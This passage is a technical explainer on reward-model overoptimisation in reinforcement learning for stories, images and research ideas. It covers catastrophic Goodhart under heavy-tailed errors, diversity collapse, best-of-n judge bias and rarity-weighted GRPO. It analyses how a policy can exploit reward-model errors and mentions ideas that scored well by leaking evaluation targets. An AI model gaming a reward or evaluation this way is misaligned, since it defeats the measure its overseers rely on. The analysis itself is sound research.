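The penalty on distance from the starting model should discourage a policy from relying on outliers. It usually measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is large when $P$ often produces outputs that were very rare under $Q$. In the worked example, the divergence between the old and new score distributions is 0.18 for run A, which raised every score by 0.3, and about 1.5 for run B, which produced scores around 9.0 one time in ten. Run B's divergence is about eight times as large because scores around 9.0 almost never occurred before training. For each run, the divergence between the stories themselves is at least as large as the divergence between their scores.

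This protection depends on high scores being rare under the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail when the starting policy's rewards have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential function. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

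Their proof makes stories with scores above some threshold $t$ slightly more common. As a concrete case, suppose that before training the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Now raise that chance to $0.2/t$, keeping the relative probabilities of the stories above the threshold the same, and likewise for those below it:

| Threshold | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in mean reward | KL divergence |
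|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 0.26 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 | 0.30 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

As the threshold rises, the gain in average reward stays near 0.3 while the penalty falls almost to zero. In the last row, 4,999 of every 5,000 stories score in the same range as before. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy's stories are no better even though its average reward is higher.

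Kwa and colleagues write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. If $V$ is light-tailed but the errors make $U$ heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no better average quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result holds even if the errors depend on quality.

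The reassuring result needs more assumptions. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the best policy's average quality rise without limit. The tails of the error also matter when selecting outputs with very high scores. If errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, high scores still tend to indicate high quality. For example, if quality and error follow normal distributions with equal variance, on average half of a story's lead in score reflects higher quality. If errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from one huge error.

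Kwa and colleagues doubt that the strong assumption of independence holds in practice. They give an example of a reward model that fails despite having no average bias and only light-tailed errors. Its scores are accurate for very good and very bad outputs but have large random errors for middling ones. Extremely high scores then come mostly from middling outputs with a large positive error, because outputs that deserve such scores are even rarer. A story reward model could have this flaw if it scored masterpieces correctly but sometimes gave a competent story an equally high score. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this general kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw overoptimisation, even though open reward models seem to have light tails.

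The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a KL penalty would increase both the reward and the divergence. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. When they searched for text that the larger model overrated, a policy that used the best example they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Neither reward model was built for stories, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

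A heavy tail is hard to rule out by sampling. If one story in 10,000 gets an extreme score, a test of 500 stories has a 95% chance of including none. Baldo and colleagues' training run generated 102,400 stories, so it would have produced about ten even if training had not made them more common.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this particular failure. A 1–10 rating and the wins and losses in RLCS already have such a range, but a Bradley-Terry score has no built-in limit. However, according to Kwa and colleagues, a limit also hides real differences when true value has a heavy tail, as with financial returns.

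### Later work on heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a related result a few months later by studying how the correlation between a goal and a measure changes as the measure rises. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that this gap is independent of the goal. It examines two kinds of dependence and concludes that how the gap and the goal are linked matters.

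*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. Across the three rows of the table above, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from 0.31 to 1.61 and then 3.71, while the KL divergence falls. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence bounds the average reward if the reward has sub-Weibull tails, which can be heavy but fall faster than the $1/t^3$ in the example. The limit restricts how much a policy can gain from extreme scores, but those gains could still come from stories that the reward model overrates.

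## Two experiments on high scores: filtering outliers in images, seeking the best research idea

An unusually high score can mean that an output is the best in its batch or that the reward model has badly overrated it. Two experiments from early 2026 treat such outputs in opposite ways. One drops unusual images from training. The other searches thousands of research ideas for a single outstanding one, and in that experiment training raised the average score but not the highest score.

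### Why training makes images look alike

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximize PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. PickScore measures general preference, not creativity. They wanted to prevent a common side effect of reinforcement learning, in which outputs become more alike as the reward rises.

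To measure variety, they generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts and computed the average distance between images for the same prompt, using DreamSim, a model of visual similarity tuned on human judgments. The original generator scored 0.75. After standard GRPO training it scored 0.38, and many images repeated the same breed of animal, pose and background. The smaller models that Deshpande and colleagues trained on a word game lost variety in a similar way.

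This can happen even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting policy. The policy that does this best is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the starting policy's probability of producing image $x$ and $r(x)$ is the image's reward. Suppose two images start out equally likely and score 0.60 and 0.65. With β at 0.05, the best policy produces the second image 2.7 times as often as the first. With β at 0.005, it produces it about 22,000 times as often. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single highest-scoring image, unless several images tie for first place.

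Real training stops well before this point, but its updates push in the same direction. Once the policy favours one kind of image, it samples other kinds less often and so gets less feedback on them. The KL penalty can't fully prevent this, because training also estimates the penalty from the images the policy samples. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, adding a weak penalty raised the variety score only from 0.38 to 0.42.

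### Dropping outliers from each update

Liu and colleagues propose *reward-concentrated sampling* as one remedy. The policy generates twice as many images as it needs and trains only on the half whose scores are closest together. They compare this with *reward-contrasted sampling*, which keeps images whose scores are far apart.

Suppose eight images score 0.20, 0.35, 0.46, 0.50, 0.52, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.95, and the update uses four of them. The scores here are invented, and the advantages follow from the GRPO formula:

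| Method | Scores kept | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.46, 0.50, 0.52, 0.57 | −1.33, −0.32, +0.19, +1.45 |
| Contrasted | 0.20, 0.35, 0.46, 0.95 | −1.03, −0.50, −0.11, +1.64 |

The image that scored 0.95 is the only one whose probability rises with contrasted sampling, but the policy never learns from it with concentrated sampling. Liu and colleagues argue that large differences in reward sharpen the policy too much, and that removing them preserves variety. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the two rows are about the same size. The filter changes which images the policy learns from more than how strongly it learns. This may also be why the narrow spread of rewards didn't slow training, even though Razin and colleagues' theorem might suggest it would.

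Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints with about the same reward and found that concentrated sampling produced 8.56% to 30.77% more diversity than contrasted sampling, depending on which of four measures they used. When they compared checkpoints with about the same diversity, concentrated sampling had 37.74% higher reward. The two gains come from different points in training, so no single model has both. The reward percentage also depends on how they rescaled PickScore to run from 0 to 1.

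Both figures compare the filter with its opposite rather than with ordinary training, so they could partly reflect harm from contrasted sampling. In a fairer test in a later appendix, both methods generate 16 images per prompt, but one trains on all 16 and the other on a selected eight. Training on the selected eight led to 6% to 31% more diversity and 36% more reward. A run that trained on a random eight would separate the effect of the selection from that of the smaller group.

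It is less clear that the filter removes outliers in reward. In the original description, the filter compares the images' scores, but in the later appendix it compares their DreamSim features and keeps the images that look most alike. The reward model then scores only the selected images, so the filter can't use scores to choose among the 16. It would keep an image that PickScore overrates if the image looked like the others, and it could drop one with an ordinary score for looking different. Liu and colleagues report that groups of similar-looking images tend to have higher average rewards and less variance, which may be why they kept the name.

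No human judged the images. The researchers used PickScore both as the training reward and to measure the final reward, and they measured diversity automatically. They also don't report the best reward for each prompt, so the filter may have improved typical images at the expense of exceptional ones. People could test this by comparing the high-scoring images that the filter discarded with the ones it kept. If they preferred the discarded images, the filter would be removing the outputs that matter most in creative work.

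Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding variety directly, by giving each image a bonus for its average distance from the others in its group. In a test of the separate parts of their method, the bonus raised DreamSim diversity by 49.8%, compared with 24.2% for the filter. When diversity was measured with a different image model, CLIP, both gains were about 29%, so part of the bonus's lead may come from using DreamSim in both the reward and the measurement. The bonus led on the other two measures. The researchers cap it because a noisy or off-topic image can be very different from the rest without being good.

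### Research ideas: a higher average, the same best

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained a language model to propose improvements to how other models learn. Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), reports the same experiment. For each idea, a coding agent writes the program, a cluster of GPUs runs it, and the measured result becomes the reward. The experiment therefore shows what training does to the best outputs when the reward doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the idea.

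In the first of two settings, the ideas had to improve a GRPO program that teaches a small model mathematics, and the reward was the small model's accuracy on held-out questions. In the second, the ideas had to improve the training of a small language model from scratch, and the reward was 1 divided by its prediction loss. An idea that failed to run received a reward of 0 in either setting. The policy, Qwen3-30B, proposed 256 ideas per round in the first setting and 128 in the second.

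The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds in the first setting, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds in the second. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The averages could have risen without any idea getting better. The unmodified programs score 0.480 and about 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched the unmodified program, these shares of the ideas would have had to run to produce the reported averages:

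| Setting | Unmodified program | Average reward | Share of ideas that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching mathematics | 0.480 | 0.253 → 0.343 | 53% → 71% |
| Training from scratch | 0.307 | 0.194 → 0.246 | 63% → 80% |

Some ideas did better or worse, but the calculation shows how much the zeros matter. Si and colleagues report the second rise as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. These figures appear to be 1 divided by the average reward, zeros included, so they don't describe the typical loss of the programs that worked.

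Si and colleagues think this happened because the policy learned to propose simple ideas. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often, probably because they were more complex. The policy's reasoning then became much shorter. In the second setting, the policy also settled on two easy changes, replacing one standard normalisation layer with another and averaging the model's weights over training. These two changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas before the policy's training and 119 at the end.

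That left nine other ideas per round, down from 77. Suppose neither common change is ever a breakthrough but one in a hundred of the other ideas is. The chance of at least one breakthrough in a round would fall from 54% to 9%, even as the average reward rose.

The reward is measured, but it still has weaknesses. A good idea gets 0 if the coding agent can't implement it, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise. They also had to lock the evaluation settings because some ideas had scored well during development by letting the model see the text it was supposed to predict.

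The result could be blamed on the coding agent or the training method, depending on how it is interpreted. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses it to test whether language models choose the same next step as researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the training objective, reasoning that over 90% of ideas already ran. The researchers' choice was a better coding agent. The 90% figure comes from Claude models' ideas in the second setting, not from the model that Si and colleagues trained. If 90% of that model's ideas had run and matched the unmodified program, its average reward would have started at about 0.28 instead of 0.194.

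Even with a better coding agent, GRPO would still maximise the average reward, so it would not encourage the policy to risk many failures for one exceptional success. Si and colleagues tried adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. They saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped those runs early.

Another method, *evolutionary search*, did find better ideas. It keeps the model's weights fixed and includes successful ideas from earlier rounds in each new prompt. Some new ideas must combine those successes, while others must be completely different. Within ten rounds, the best idea in the first setting reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified program. In the second, the best idea cut the time to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The search used Claude and GPT-5 models, so this isn't a direct comparison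 with reinforcement learning on Qwen3. But with GPT-5, the search also beat simply sampling the same number of ideas, which suggests building on the best earlier results helped.

### When the best output matters more than the typical one

Someone who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story sees only one story, so the typical output matters most, but a team that asks for a hundred product ideas and develops one can ignore the other 99.

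*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) argues that organisations usually want a few great ideas rather than a high average. In its model, the quality of the idea a group selects depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can recognise the best ones. The paper found that groups whose members worked alone before meeting produced more and better ideas than groups that worked together throughout, and were better at recognising the good ones.

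A simple version of this relationship applies to a policy and a judge. If quality and the judge's scores follow normal distributions, the output with the highest score out of $n$ has an expected quality of

$$\mu + r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of quality, and $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and quality. The factor $m_n$ is the average height of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one output, 1.03 for four and 2.51 for a hundred.

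Suppose a consistent policy writes stories with a mean quality of 6.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a varied policy has a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8:

| How someone picks the story | Consistent policy | Varied policy |
|---|---|---|
| One story at random | 6.30 | 6.00 |
| Best of 100, perfect judge | 7.55 | 8.01 |
| Best of 100, judge with a correlation of 0.5 | 6.93 | 7.00 |
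| Best of 100, judge with a correlation of 0.2 | 6.55 | 6.40 |

With a perfect judge, the varied policy is better when there are at least four stories to choose from. With a hundred stories, it is better only if the judge's correlation with quality is above 0.40. A team with a poor judge would do better with the consistent policy, even though the varied one writes more masterpieces.

### Why picking the best puts more demand on the judge

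Random errors mostly cancel out in an average score, but not in the winner's score, because an output is more likely to win if the judge has overrated it. For example, suppose quality and the judge's errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. A random story's score is right on average, but the winner out of ten is overrated by an average of 0.54 points, the winner out of 100 by 0.89, and the winner out of 1,000 by 1.15. Heavy-tailed errors would make the overrating much worse, as the previous section explained.

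A second judge helps if its errors are independent of the first's. In the example, averaging the scores of two equally good judges reduces the winner's overrating from 0.89 to 0.51 and raises its true lead over the average story from 0.89 to 1.02. Errors that the two judges share would reduce the benefit.

Even when the reward is measured, the highest score overstates how good the winning idea is. Si and colleagues report 69.4% accuracy, the highest score among about 500 ideas. Each idea's score is itself the highest accuracy its model reached during training, and all the scores come from the same validation questions, so some of the winner's lead is probably luck. Rerunning the best few ideas with different random seeds and new questions would give a fairer estimate. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the best ideas also work on other data or at a larger scale.

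### Giving more weight to rare solutions

For questions with right-or-wrong answers, researchers often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is the average reward, and pass@k is the average of the best reward in $k$ attempts. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a policy solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and after training it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 40%, while pass@10 falls from 97% to 50%.

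Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, try to prevent this by giving more weight to unusual solutions. The policy makes eight attempts at a problem, and a larger model from the same family groups them by overall strategy, ignoring differences in wording. A separate check decides which answers are correct. The method then divides each attempt's GRPO advantage by a power of the size of its group:

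$$A'_i = \frac{A_i}{f_i^{\,\alpha}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of attempts that use the same strategy as attempt $i$, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. When α is 0, this is standard GRPO.

Suppose that, of eight attempts at solving $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, five are correct using the quadratic formula, one is correct using factoring, and two are wrong. Each correct attempt initially has an advantage of +0.58. With α at 1, the factoring attempt stays at +0.58, while each quadratic-formula attempt drops to +0.12. The two strategies then have the same total weight, although one is five times as common. If all eight attempts are correct, the weights have no effect because every advantage is zero.

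Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems in mathematics, physics and medicine. The table gives the average of pass@k for all values of $k$ from 1 to 256:

| Test | Before training | Standard GRPO | With rarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
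| Medical diagnosis | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

On three of the four tests, when given many attempts, the model did worse after standard GRPO training than before it. The rarity weights reversed this loss, although on Humanity's Last Exam they only brought the model back to where it started. The differences are modest. On the 60 AIME questions, taken from two years of the exam, the gain over standard GRPO was fewer than four questions. On the newer Qwen3-8B, the method beat two other ways of encouraging exploration by 0.003 to 0.016. Hu and colleagues also report that their method covered more of the solution strategies identified by people, which is more direct evidence of variety.

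Checking correctness seems essential. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) tested a bonus for varied answers to mathematics problems. When the bonus applied to every answer, or only to wrong ones, the policy wrote longer and longer responses, which earned more of the bonus, and its test results fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but didn't restore accuracy. Applying the bonus only to correct answers avoided the problem.

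Stories have no such check, so the choice of which unusual ones get the extra weight would have to depend on a reward model. DARLING, an earlier method that Hu and colleagues discuss, combines a quality score with a diversity score and reportedly improves both usefulness and novelty in creative writing and mathematics.

Using Hu and colleagues' formula with a learned reward would be risky because it gives more weight to rare outputs whether their advantages are positive or negative. Suppose six stories all have an advantage of −0.5. Five are similar space adventures and the sixth is unlike the others. With α at 1, each space adventure's advantage shrinks to −0.1, while the unusual story keeps its −0.5. If the reward model has underrated that story because it is strange, training will penalize it five times as heavily as each space adventure. Applying the weights only to positive advantages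 would remove this difference, but the unusual story would still need an above-average score to benefit.
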